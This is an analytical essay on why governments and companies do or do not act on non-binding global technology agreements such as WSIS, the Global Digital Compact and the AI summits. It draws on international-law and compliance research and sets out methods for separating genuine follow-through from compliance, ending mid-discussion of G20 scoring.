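# What Makes Governments and Companies Act on Non-Binding Global Technology Agreements

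## Non-binding technology forums and what counts as follow-through

At international technology forums, governments discuss digital policy with one another and, in most cases, with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The forums usually end with a declaration, a plan of action or a chair's summary. Any commitments in these texts are nearly always soft law, meaning written international commitments that create no legal obligation. Some still lead to budgets, programmes and new rules, while others have no visible result. Knowing why would help people who design or fund these forums.

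### Soft law and treaties

An international agreement is legally a treaty if the governments making it show that they intend to be bound, and soft law if they don't, as Guzman explains in *The Design of International Agreements* (2003). The North American Free Trade Agreement was a treaty, while the 1988 Basel Accord, in which banking supervisors agreed how much capital banks should hold, was soft law.

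Guzman thinks the word "binding" can mislead, because many treaties have no means of enforcement and governments also adjust their behaviour to non-binding texts. He claims only that, other things equal, a government suffers more for breaking a treaty than for breaking a non-binding agreement.

Legal form is also only one of the choices negotiators make. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) distinguishes it from monitoring arrangements and from depth, which is how far a commitment requires a party to depart from what it would otherwise do. A non-binding pledge that requires expensive change under close review can be more demanding than a treaty that only confirms what its parties already do.

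### Why governments choose non-binding texts

One reason is speed, since treaties usually need approval at home before they take effect. The United States and Russia concluded a treaty on nuclear arms cuts on 24 May 2002, but according to Raustiala's notes, the US Senate didn't consent until March 2003 and the Russian Duma until May. A declaration doesn't need this approval and applies from the day delegates adopt it.

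Governments also want room to adapt. At the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in 2003 and 2005, they agreed on worldwide targets for connecting people and institutions. The summit's *Plan of Action* (2003) left each country free to set its own national targets based on its circumstances, and described itself as "an evolving platform".

Disagreement also leads governments to choose non-binding agreements, which may be attainable when treaties are not, as the lawyer Oscar Schachter observed in 1977 (quoted in Raustiala). In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its twenty-year review of the World Summit by consensus, although the United States, Russia and Iran disassociated themselves from parts of the text, according to *Twenty Years On* (Payne and McDonald, 2026). This looseness got the text adopted but also weakened it. Payne and McDonald value the text as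 something to cite when a government strays from it, but they think the disassociations cast doubt on its use for holding anyone to account.

The remaining reason is protection from legal liability. Guzman argues that when a company breaks a contract with another company, it pays damages that the victim receives, but when a state breaks an international agreement, it loses reputation and no one gains what it loses. Legal form, monitoring and dispute settlement make a promise more credible, but they also increase this loss if the state breaks the promise.

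Suppose a promise is worth *B* to the parties together if they keep it, they keep it with probability *q*, and they lose *L* if they break it. Its expected value is *qB* − (1 − *q*)*L*. In an invented example, *B* is 100. As soft law, the promise has a 60% chance of being kept and the loss from a breach is 10, so it is worth 60 − 4 = 56. As a treaty, it has a 70% chance and the loss is 80, so it is worth 70 − 24 = 46, and the parties do better with soft law. If the treaty raised the chance to 90%, it would be worth 90 − 8 = 82, and the parties would do much better with the treaty. Soft law therefore suits promises that parties may well fail to keep despite trying, and that legal force would make only slightly more likely to be kept. Guzman assumes, without testing it, that soft law changes behaviour less than a treaty does.

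### The main forums

**WSIS.** The World Summit on the Information Society met in Geneva on 10–12 December 2003 and in Tunis on 16–18 November 2005, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. ITU counted 176 countries at Geneva, and companies and civil society groups also took part. The two sessions produced four texts. One of them, the Plan of Action, contains ten targets for 2015 and eleven Action Lines, which are policy areas such as infrastructure, skills and security. UN agencies coordinate the work on each Action Line. The UN General Assembly reviewed progress in 2015 and again in its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), where it asked those agencies for road maps with possible targets and indicators by 2027. Payne and McDonald note with surprise that no such road map existed before.

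The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) came out of the Tunis session. Governments, companies, engineers, academics and campaigners meet there every year but take no decisions. They produce session reports, and smaller groups write policy papers between meetings. More than 170 national, regional and youth forums now exist alongside the global one. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly made the IGF permanent.

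The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) is a committee of governments that reports to the UN's Economic and Social Council. Each year it reviews follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), using a report from the Secretary-General, and other groups can contribute. Its secretariat is UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. UNCTAD's longer review, *Implementing World Summit on the Information Society Outcomes* (2025), also drew on more than 180 answers to a questionnaire.

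The UN Secretary-General proposed the **Global Digital Compact** in 2021 to set out shared principles for an "open, free and secure digital future for all", according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. UN member states negotiated it, with submissions from companies and civil society, and adopted it in September 2024. In it, governments made non-binding commitments on digital cooperation and agreed to start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI. They will review it in September 2027.

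The UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace began in 2004 among small groups of government experts and have been open to every member state since 2019. Companies and civil society have a limited role. The best-known product of the talks is a 2015 list of eleven voluntary norms, one of which is that states should not use cyber operations to damage another country's critical infrastructure. In 2025 governments agreed to make the talks a permanent UN process.

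Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three in May 2024, February 2025 and February 2026. The host chooses whom to invite, typically heads of government, ministers and the leaders of AI companies. Governments issue declarations, and companies have also made their own pledges, most notably at Seoul, where developers of advanced AI promised to publish how they would handle severe risks.

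**The UN AI Dialogue.** The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Dialogue covers only civilian AI and meets once a year for up to two days, with a panel of 40 scientists presenting its annual report. The first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The two co-chairs write a summary that governments do not negotiate, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that this reduces its political weight. The next meeting is in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*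 (2026) explains that its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task because they must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will go into the 2027 review of the Compact.

WSIS, the Compact, the cyberspace talks and the AI summits have produced commitments that a government could keep or break. The IGF produces discussion, CSTD reviews commitments made elsewhere, and the UN AI Dialogue has so far produced a summary. A forum without commitments may still change what people do, but a compliance score is the wrong way to measure that.

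### Compliance, implementation and effectiveness

One of the ten WSIS targets for 2015 was to connect "universities, colleges, secondary schools and primary schools with ICTs" (information and communication technologies). For primary and secondary schools alone, whether a country followed through depends on which of several measures is used.

Compliance is behaviour that matches a commitment, whatever the reason for it. A country complies if its schools have the connection by 2015. Implementation means the laws, budgets, programmes or procedures that a party adopts to carry out the commitment, such as a ministry's scheme to buy computers. Effectiveness is how much the commitment reduces the problem it addresses, which here would mean that pupils learn more or leave school with useful skills. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, a review of earlier research, makes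 the same distinctions and warns that a badly designed agreement can have high compliance but little impact.

Georgia is an example of implementation without compliance. Its government set up a programme called Deer Leap to provide computers and internet access in all schools by 2008. ITU's *Connect all secondary schools and primary schools with ICTs* records that the country missed the goal and that the government then renewed the pledge in its programme for 2008–2012.

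A government can also comply without implementing anything, because the WSIS delegates never specified which technology the target for schools covered. The statisticians who later tracked the target included radio and television, and broadcasters have served schools since the 1920s. A government whose schools all had a working radio in 2003 could claim success in 2015 without passing a law or spending anything.

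Connecting a school to the internet also doesn't guarantee that its pupils benefit. ITU found that many schools in developing countries keep their internet access for administration, yet these schools still count as connected. Conversely, a country could miss the target and still help its pupils considerably if the pledge led it to raise the share of connected schools from 10% to 70% and it trained teachers as well.

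None of these measures shows whether the pledge made any difference. In 2009 the Australian government committed money to bring optical fibre to 90% of schools over eight years. This fits the WSIS target well, but a rich country with its own broadband plans would probably have done it without the summit. For judging a forum, follow-through means action by a government or company to carry out a commitment beyond what it would have done anyway. Measuring this requires a comparison with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the forum or commitment, which nobody can observe directly. The governments that accept a commitment are also often the ones already inclined to keep it.

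Even plain compliance is hard to establish. Simmons notes that negotiators often write texts that permit several readings, that governments can be deliberately vague or slow, and that some try in good faith and still fall short. She also distinguishes compliance with a general rule from compliance with a ruling by a third party, such as a trade panel. Observers can more easily agree on whether a government obeyed a ruling, because a ruling is specific. None of the forums above issues rulings, so observers can only measure compliance with general rules, which is harder.

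### Features that might make a difference

People who design these forums can vary six things. Each works, if it works, through information, reputation, capacity or material cost.

| Feature | What it is | Expected mechanism | In the school pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | How precisely and firmly the text states who will do what by when | Information: others can tell a kept promise from a broken one | "Broadband in every primary school by 2015" instead of "connect schools with ICTs" |
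| Indicators | Defined measurements for tracking progress | Information: outsiders can compare countries and years | Share of schools with internet access |
| Reporting duties | An expectation that each party regularly states what it has done | Information, plus some capacity, since ministries must collect the data | A yearly national return on connected schools |
| Peer review | Assessment of one party's record by other parties under an agreed procedure | Reputation: officials want to avoid a poor showing before their equals | Other countries' officials question the education ministry |
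| Funding | Money or technical help for carrying out the commitment | Capacity: willing governments become able to act | Grants for satellite links in remote areas |
| Outside consequences | Costs that lenders, customers, regulators or others impose from beyond the forum | Material cost: neglect becomes expensive | A lender holds back part of an education loan |

The mechanisms depend on each other. Simmons describes reputation as the central one for scholars who see agreements as tools for solving common problems. In their view, governments expect that breaking a promise today will hurt them more later, when others hesitate to deal with them. This only works if others notice the broken promise, so peer review does little without decent information. Simmons adds that transparency and the chance to reciprocate work best where a small group deals with each other repeatedly, as in the European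 Union, which is very different from a two-day meeting of 163 delegations.

Some of the pressure is domestic. Simmons reviews work on governments that sign agreements partly to overcome opponents at home. For example, an education minister who wants money for school computers can cite an international pledge to press a reluctant finance ministry, even if other countries don't care about the pledge.

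### The managerial and enforcement views

Scholars disagree about which of these mechanisms matters most, and the disagreement goes back to why governments break promises.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American scholars, set out the managerial view in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They think governments generally intend to keep their agreements, and fail mostly because the language is ambiguous or they lack money, staff or technical skill, and sometimes because large changes take time. They recommend clearer obligations, open information, negotiation and practical help, because penalties don't work well when a government has misread the text or lacks engineers.

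George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered them in 1996 with what became the enforcement view. They accepted that compliance was often high and that few governments faced penalties, but argued that this was because governments comply easily with agreements that require little of them. As commitments get deeper, governments gain more by quietly breaking them, and only a credible penalty can offset that gain. A high compliance rate may therefore mean that the commitments are shallow.

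If the managerial view is right, failures should cluster where the text is vague or the government is poor, and clearer wording and funding should improve compliance most. If the enforcement view is right, compliance should fall as promises require more, even where the text is clear and the party has plenty of money. Promises that require little cannot distinguish the two views, because parties should mostly keep them under either. The best test is a clear promise that requires a large sacrifice from a party well able to make it, with no penalty for breaking the promise. Georgia's missed deadline does not meet these conditions, because Georgia may have lacked the means to comply. A wealthy AI company's promise to delay a profitable product until it passes a safety test comes much closer, particularly if its rivals have promised nothing.

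A third group, the realists, doubts that agreements have much effect in either case. Hans Morgenthau, whom Simmons cites, accepted that states had mostly observed international law, but he attributed this to shared interests and the balance of power. A realist would expect plenty of compliance with the school pledge but hardly any follow-through.

Penalties affect what governments are willing to sign, so the enforcement view does not automatically support adding them. Downs and Rocke modelled this problem for world trade rules, in work that Simmons summarises. In their model, governments are unsure what domestic industries will demand of them in the future. They expect to break a rule at some point, so they prefer mild penalties, and with mild penalties they are afraid to promise much. Harsher penalties might make existing parties keep their commitments, but they might also cause the next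 agreement to require less or attract fewer signatories.

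## How to tell whether a forum changed anything

Forum organisers often cite improvements since the forum met. An evaluator can take four steps to find out how much of the improvement is follow-through.

1. Name the commitment. A judge needs the exact sentence, its date and the parties who accepted it. "WSIS" is too broad to test, while the summit's target of connecting schools by 2015 is narrow enough.
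2. Describe the expected action. A pledge has an effect only if someone does something. For the school target, an education ministry might start a connection programme or ask for a larger budget between 2003 and 2015.
3. Estimate the counterfactual, which here is what the same ministry would have done if the summit had never adopted the target.
4. Look for evidence that would differ between the two. If the target mattered, ministries should have changed their plans after December 2003, and officials should have cited the target when they argued for money. If it didn't, countries should have stayed on their earlier course.

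Simple arithmetic shows why the third step matters. Let *R* be the level a commitment requires, *A* the level the party reaches and *C* the level it would have reached anyway. The party complies if *A* is at least as high as *R*. The depth of the commitment is *R* − *C*, and follow-through is *A* − *C*. The table applies these measures to two invented countries that pledge to connect 95% of their schools.

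| | Required (*R*) | Reached (*A*) | Without the pledge (*C*) | Complied? | Depth (*R* − *C*) | Follow-through (*A* − *C*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 95% | 96% | 95% | Yes | 0 points | 1 point |
| Poor country | 95% | 70% | 30% | No | 65 points | 40 points |

A compliance score would rank the rich country first, although the pledge changed almost nothing there. The scores researchers give G7 and G20 members for keeping summit promises have the same limitation.

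Anyone can look up *R* and *A*, but *C* is always an estimate. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) suggest two rough ways to estimate it. One assumes that the country's position would have stayed as it was on the day of the agreement, and the other extends the trend from the years before. Both fail when the country itself changes. The START agreement cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40%, which looks like a very deep cut by either method, but the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time. Downs and colleagues compare crediting START with that cut to judging NATO by how differently Germany behaved during and after the Second World War.

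Another method is to ask the people who would have had to act. Researchers asked well-placed informants in high-income countries whether the World Health Organization's voluntary code on hiring doctors and nurses from abroad had changed anything, first eleven months after its adoption and again after four years. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment of health personnel* reports that both times, most said the code had not led directly to any significant change in policy or regulation. Such interviews address causes directly, which statistics on nurse migration can't do. But an official may not know where a policy came from, or may have reasons to credit someone else.

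### Shallow promises and willing parties

Downs and colleagues argue that high compliance may only reflect shallow commitments, and they illustrate this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make very few mistakes, and the board member concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what to promise, and they rarely put years of work into a text they expect to break.

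Raustiala (2000) points out in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that for most of the whaling treaties' history, governments set the total catch at roughly what the industry wanted to take. Compliance looked almost perfect because the quotas required hardly any change. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures, so some of that compliance wasn't real.

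In the 1990s, Russia met many of its environmental commitments because its economy shrank and pollution fell with it. Compliance was low where a commitment required spending, for example to monitor radioactive waste dumped at sea, according to Victor (1997) in *Compliance with Environmental Treaties*. Averaging compliance across all these commitments would have hidden the difference.

Downs and colleagues also modelled why deeper promises are harder to keep. In their model, two countries with 100% tariffs agree to cut them, and each can gain by cheating while the other keeps its word. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. A cut of 5% is stable if the cheated country would retaliate for two periods, but even if it would retaliate forever, the largest stable cut is about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and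 the model doesn't apply where nobody gains by cheating, such as when countries only need to agree on a common technical standard.

Researchers can disagree about depth even when the data are good. Downs and colleagues treat the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as shallow because most of the cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it. In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) emphasise the five later amendments, which phased out almost all the long-lived chemicals concerned. Earlier national bans had covered aerosol sprays but not industrial uses. The first commitment may have been shallow and the later ones deep, so the answer depends on which commitment the person judging names in the first step.

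Parties that are already willing to comply are also more likely to join an agreement. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, a country can promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) covers up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had made the promise restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, against 76% for countries that hadn't. But the share of future signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed, and the IMF urged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. After correcting statistically for unmeasured reasons for signing, von Stein concluded that the promise itself did little to constrain countries.

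Beth Simmons had earlier found from the same data that signatories were up to 27% less likely to restrict payments. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection was a real problem but replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members. The timing is consistent with this, since a government might remove its restrictions to qualify for signature, in which case the treaty has changed its behaviour before it signs. Records of why finance ministries acted would settle the question better than another comparison of dates.

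At UN forums nearly every government adopts the text, so selection affects the wording more than the membership, because delegates remove whatever somebody cannot accept. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues found a similar trade-off in more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer ratifications. Offers of assistance increased participation, while monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on it. This is some reassurance for designers who fear that close scrutiny will drive governments away, although the data include only concluded treaties.

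Who signs matters especially for voluntary company pledges. A company that already publishes safety reports can promise to publish them without changing anything, and one that doesn't can decline to sign. Comparing signatories with other companies would then greatly overstate the pledge's effect.

### Internet use since the World Summit

The share of the world's people using the internet rose from 16% in 2005 to 68% in 2024, according to figures CADE cites from ITU's twenty-year report on WSIS. CADE attributes the rise to the expansion of broadband and mobile networks. The 52-point increase alone does not show that the summit contributed to it.

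The first difficulty is that governments at WSIS never promised a particular level of internet use. The closest of the summit's ten targets was for more than half of the world's people to have information and communication technologies, which include telephones, within reach. The actions to expect from governments would be steps such as subsidising rural networks, licensing new operators or lowering taxes on equipment, which affect internet use only indirectly.

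A bigger difficulty is estimating how many people would have gone online without the summit. Using the 2005 level as the baseline credits the summit with all 52 points, even though phone companies would have built networks anyway to win customers. Extending the earlier trend is better, but the result depends on the shape of the line. Suppose, for illustration, that internet use had been growing by two points a year. A straight line would reach 54% in 2024, leaving 14 points unexplained. But new technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again, and a curve like that could reach 68% without any summit.

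Almost every government took part in the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), so there is no clean control group of countries. A researcher could instead compare governments by how seriously they took the commitment. Countries that adopted a national connection plan citing the WSIS targets could be compared with countries that had no such plan but had similar incomes, prices, city populations and earlier growth in internet use.

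In an invented example, internet use rises from 15% to 45% over ten years in the countries with plans, and from 15% to 40% in the matched countries. The estimated effect of the plans is (45 − 15) − (40 − 15) = 5 points, although use grew by at least 25 points in both groups. This difference-in-differences estimate relies on the assumption that use would have grown equally fast in both groups without the plans. Governments that write plans may care more about the internet, which is the selection problem again. The researcher can partly check the assumption by comparing how fast internet use grew in the two groups before 2003.

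National averages make it hard to separate a forum's influence from commercial growth. Such growth explains the spread of phones in a capital city, but it explains internet connections in remote primary schools and village libraries less well. If these connections grew faster in countries with WSIS plans, and ministry papers showed officials using the targets to get funding for them, that would be good evidence of some influence. A researcher who found neither would have reason to doubt that influence, even though global internet use more than quadrupled.

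The comparison would still understate the summit's effect if the summit made every government slightly keener on the internet, including those that never wrote a plan, because both groups would benefit. Only the historical record could show this wider influence, for example if officials in countries without plans changed their policies and said the idea came from the summit.

### How often treaties work

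It helps to know how often international agreements succeed before judging any one of them, because a rare event needs stronger evidence than a common one. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the broadest attempt to find out, a review of treaties that they published with colleagues in 2022. The team found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries, then statistically pooled the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

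Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break the treaties.

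The team also compared four features of the treaties outside trade and finance: enforcement and procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. Treaties from larger negotiating forums tended to have smaller effects. Treaties from economic organisations such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, unlike those from UN agencies.

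These results should worry anyone designing a UN forum, but they are correlations. Governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to comply with, so the selection problem affects this finding too. Small forums may do better because their members already agreed with each other. The 224 studies also cover a tiny part of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist, and researchers probably prefer treaties with good data. Where there are few good studies, failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that there was none.

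Evidence about treaties does not automatically apply to soft law. If governments lose more by breaking a treaty than by breaking a declaration, as Guzman assumes, and treaties without enforcement mostly fail, then declarations without enforcement should do worse. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because governments choose the legal form to suit the problem, and they may promise more when the promise creates no legal liability.

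Another result in the review favours soft law. Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signature found larger effects than studies that measured them from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that contact and persuasion during the negotiations may matter more than the later legal process, and negotiating a declaration involves both. Selection could also explain the pattern, since governments may sign just after changing their policy, as many IMF members did.

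Another reason for caution is that the meta-analysis measured effectiveness, meaning whether treaties achieved their aims. A pledge may lead a ministry to spend money it would not otherwise have spent and still do too little to change a national health or pollution figure. The meta-analysis would count that follow-through as a failure.

The result on transparency needs particular care because parties may not follow a treaty's reporting clause. By 2010, more than 100 of the 186 parties to the International Plant Protection Convention had not started the reporting they had committed to, according to Benveniste and colleagues. A comparison of treaties with and without reporting clauses therefore partly measures the effect of clauses that parties did not follow.

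The result also depends on what counts as enforcement. The published plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" as an enforcement mechanism, along with fines and legal penalties. The later summary gives only financial sanctions and expulsion as examples. A UN forum can criticise a government publicly but cannot fine it, so its organisers can't tell from this result whether criticism works.

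The review is most useful for setting a starting expectation. Outside trade and finance, an agreement without enforcement will probably have no measurable effect on the problem it addresses. Someone who thinks a particular declaration had such an effect should be able to show how.

### Ambitious goals without binding targets

Many forum declarations centre on an ambitious goal with no legal duty attached. Benveniste and colleagues looked for such goals in 696 environmental agreements on 73 issues. They found 204 agreements with a goal they considered specific and ambitious, but 111 of these also had binding technical targets for the same purpose. The other 93 relied on the goal alone. These 93 belonged to 18 regime complexes (groups of agreements on the same issue), eight of which dealt with global or regional problems.

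For these eight, the researchers asked whether governments had afterwards set up ways to measure progress and adopted costly policies that departed from the expected trend. They found no such change for fisheries, plant pests, haze in Southeast Asia, desertification or climate change before the 2015 Paris Agreement. They then searched the histories of the remaining three, oil pollution from ships, acid rain in Europe and damage to the ozone layer, for signs of six mechanisms through which a goal might have influenced policy.

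| Mechanism | How the goal would change policy | Oil pollution | Acid rain | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic information | Governments learn what others want and coordinate around the goal | None | None | None |
| Expertise | Governments gain scientific or policy knowledge that they lacked | None | None | None |
| Legitimacy | Governments come to accept the goal as right | None | Unlikely | None |
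| Orchestration | Cities, companies and other bodies act on the goal voluntarily | None | None | None |
| Mobilisation | Campaigners and voters use the goal to press a reluctant government | None | Marginal | Possible |
| Catalysation | Support grows in countries that already favour action, and they bring others along | None | None | Possible |

In 1973, governments declared that they would eliminate intentional oil pollution from ships, and almost all tanker owners later installed expensive pollution-control equipment. The American government's 1977 threat to require the equipment on every tanker entering its ports explains this change better than the 1973 goal does.

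To address acid rain, governments promised in 1979 to limit and gradually reduce air pollution. In 1985, 21 of them agreed to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30%, and the signatories met the target. But most western European governments had already committed to major reductions by 1983. Britain was the only important country that the agreements might have influenced. It refused to sign in 1985 and began to change course in 1986. By then North Sea gas was replacing coal, the scientific evidence was firmer and environmental parties were winning votes, so Benveniste and colleagues conclude that the goal played a marginal role at most.

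The ozone case is stronger. In December 1987 Britain led the opposition to phasing out the most harmful chemicals, but by March 1989 it was hosting an international conference on saving the ozone layer. The participants agreed that a ban should be the "ultimate objective", a phrase from the Montreal Protocol's preamble. Britain's change of position and the delegates' use of the goal's wording are the kind of evidence the fourth step calls for. But in the meantime a scientific panel had reported that ozone was disappearing sooner and faster than models had predicted, and campaigners had called for a boycott of spray cans. Benveniste and colleagues think the phase-out might have happened without the goal.

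Their count of two in eight is therefore an upper limit, not a success rate of 25%. In both cases, a large group of governments and campaigners already wanted action, and the goal could at most have helped them win over undecided countries. The researchers found no sign that goals influence firmly opposed governments.

The study is less informative about numerical targets such as those of WSIS. Benveniste and colleagues define an aspirational goal as a precise one, but the goals they list for acid rain and ozone have no numbers or deadlines. The 1985 ozone convention, for instance, committed governments to protecting people and the environment from harm caused by changes to the ozone layer, which gives no way to measure whether a ministry has fallen short.

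### Soft law with regular review

Two collections of case studies are more hopeful. Dinah Shelton, an American law professor, led a three-year project on soft law for the American Society of International Law, which covered human rights, the environment, arms control, and trade and finance, and led to a book in 2000. *Commitment and Compliance* (de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons 1999) summarizes Shelton's talk on the early findings. Shelton considered monitoring and follow-up crucial. The Helsinki accords, in which European and North American governments made promises about security and human rights, had fairly good monitoring and compliance. Environmental commitments among Asia-Pacific economies had little follow-up and poor compliance.

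The pattern has exceptions. Shelton also reported that compliance with the Helsinki accords was declining by then, while it was improving for human rights agreements in the Americas, where follow-up had been weak. Nearly all of the soft law in the project supplemented binding law, so it isn't clear how much the non-binding part contributed. All the cases involved parties who meant to make a genuine effort. Because the project studied compliance, it can't show what these parties would have done without the agreements.

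*The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) collects fourteen case studies from eight areas of environmental policy. One of its main subjects is implementation review, in which the parties share data, examine performance, deal with failures and adjust the commitments. Victor (1997) reports that the bodies formally responsible for this review were typically weak or did not exist, but that a wider set of organisations shared the work in a fairly coordinated way.

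The editors concluded that non-binding commitments can work when this kind of review accompanies them. Part of the reason is that keen governments don't have to wait for reluctant ones. Victor (1997) cites European declarations on nitrogen oxides and North Sea pollution, in which leading countries accepted stricter commitments than others. Norway joined the nitrogen oxides declaration under pressure from its Nordic neighbours, which were especially vulnerable to acid rain.

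Flexibility also helped governments that wanted to do little. The expensive North Sea commitments on nutrient pollution applied only to waters flowing into sensitive areas. Norway's parliament decided that the country's whole coast was sensitive, while Britain declared that its North Sea coast had no sensitive areas. Both governments could then say they were complying with the same text.

Victor (1997) admits that missing data made it very hard to judge the effectiveness of a voluntary scheme under which governments could refuse imports of hazardous chemicals. Whether a binding version would have done better is a matter of informed opinion.

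These case studies conflict with the statistical work less than they seem to, because a meta-analysis estimates an average effect, while a case study can show that an effect is possible in favourable conditions. Soft law with regular review could work in a handful of well-run regimes and still fail in most places where governments try it.

The choice of cases widens the gap. Shelton's project studied commitments that the parties took seriously, and several of the areas that Victor and colleagues studied involve rich northern European countries with strong environmental movements. Benveniste and colleagues searched every agreement they could find, which kept them from picking only successes. But they deliberately looked for goals without binding targets or precise obligatory procedures, so their results are weak evidence about goals that governments combine with a strong review procedure.

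The methods also differ in what researchers can observe. A meta-analysis can include whether a treaty provided for oversight or transparency, but the case-study researchers could find out whether governments submitted their data and whether anyone used them. However, a researcher who follows a review for years may credit it with changes that a keen government would have made anyway.

Benveniste and colleagues found possible influence in only two areas, ozone and European air pollution, and both are among the eight that Victor and colleagues studied. In both areas governments reported data regularly and revised their commitments as they learned more. Negotiators of the second sulphur agreement, in 1994, calculated targets with models that drew on two decades of work on emissions and their effects. Some of what looks like the influence of a goal may therefore have come from this regular review.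 Both areas also had a strong coalition in favour of action from early on, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

Victor, one of the editors, later argued in *Enforcing International Law* (2000) that the evidence for soft or absent enforcement in environmental agreements is misleading and does not apply to global warming. His argument fits the earlier case studies if review mainly helps governments that want to act but aren't sure how. When action is expensive and rivals may not follow, a forum's organisers should expect much less from review alone.

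## Which wording and preparation go with kept promises

The organisers of a forum can influence how negotiators word its pledges and which ministers meet around it, though they can't decide how much a government wants to act. The largest body of evidence on whether these choices matter comes from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the G20, which adds emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. Their leaders make hundreds of non-binding promises at summits. Researchers at the University of Toronto have scored how well members keep some of these promises every year since 1996 for the G7 and since 2008 for the G20.

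### How researchers score summit promises

The scoring rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (last updated May 2026). Coders first search the summit's documents for commitments. A passage counts only if it states a distinct action or goal, is precise enough to measure, binds the members politically, concerns the future, and commits the members themselves or bodies they control.

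Whether coders count a statement as a commitment depends largely on its verb. "Will" and "pledge" normally qualify, "welcome" and "recognise the importance of" don't, and "support" depends on the context. "Peace" on its own is too vague to count, but "growth" is specific enough because economists measure it as growth in GDP. One sentence can contain several commitments. If leaders promise to import less energy by saving energy and developing alternative sources, coders count two commitments because each action can be measured separately.

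G20 leaders made 3,656 commitments between 2008 and 2024, and researchers had assessed 447 of them, or about 12%, according to Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*. The 447 aren't a random sample. The selectors try to cover the summit's main themes and documents, but under the manual they may also favour commitments that governments can meet within a year and that have reliable information available.

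An analyst then looks at what each member did before the next summit. Full or nearly full compliance scores +1, and failure scores −1. A score of 0 means the work is unfinished or something outside the executive branch, such as a parliament, has blocked it. The researchers convert an average score *S* to a percentage using 50 × (*S* + 1). If seven members score +1, one scores 0 and one scores −1, the average is 6/9, which converts to about 83%.

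These percentages are easy to misread because a partly kept promise counts as half. G20 members average 71% but fully met only 54% of their commitments, according to Rapson and Kirton (2024) in *AI for Global Governance*. For both figures to hold, members must have partly met about a third of their commitments. The G7 averages 77%, with 62% fully met.

Some scoring rules also affect the results. Analysts give −1 when they search every likely source and find nothing, so a government that publishes little may score badly even if it has acted. The G20 Research Group adds that a −1 need not mean unwillingness, since some policies take longer than one summit cycle. Other rules can raise scores, because a minister's speech repeating the pledge counts as a weak form of compliant action.

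Analysts look for deliberate effort after the summit but don't need evidence that the summit caused it. The Global Governance Program even allows that a government could count as complying if it fulfils a commitment by chance. The scores therefore measure compliance but can't by themselves show that the summit caused it.

### Which features go with higher scores

Rapson and Kirton analysed 5,994 G7 and 7,940 G20 assessments from summits up to 2021. Each assessment covers one member's record on one commitment. Their binomial regression estimates how each feature relates to the chance of compliance when the other features stay the same. The table gives their G20 results, with the last column calculated from the 54% average.

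| Feature of the G20 commitment or summit | Reported effect | Chance of full compliance, from a 54% base |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers met on the subject before the summit | +55% | 65% |
| Ministers met on the subject after the summit | +49% | 64% |
| Stronger binding language | +37% | 62% |
| Multi-year timeframe | −37% | 43% |
| Specific date | −40% | 41% |
| Sum of money | −55% | 35% |

These are almost certainly changes in odds, which this kind of regression normally produces, although Rapson and Kirton call them changes in "probability". Their largest G20 effect, for promises on macroeconomic policy, is +110%. Raising a 54% probability by 110% would give 113%, which is impossible.

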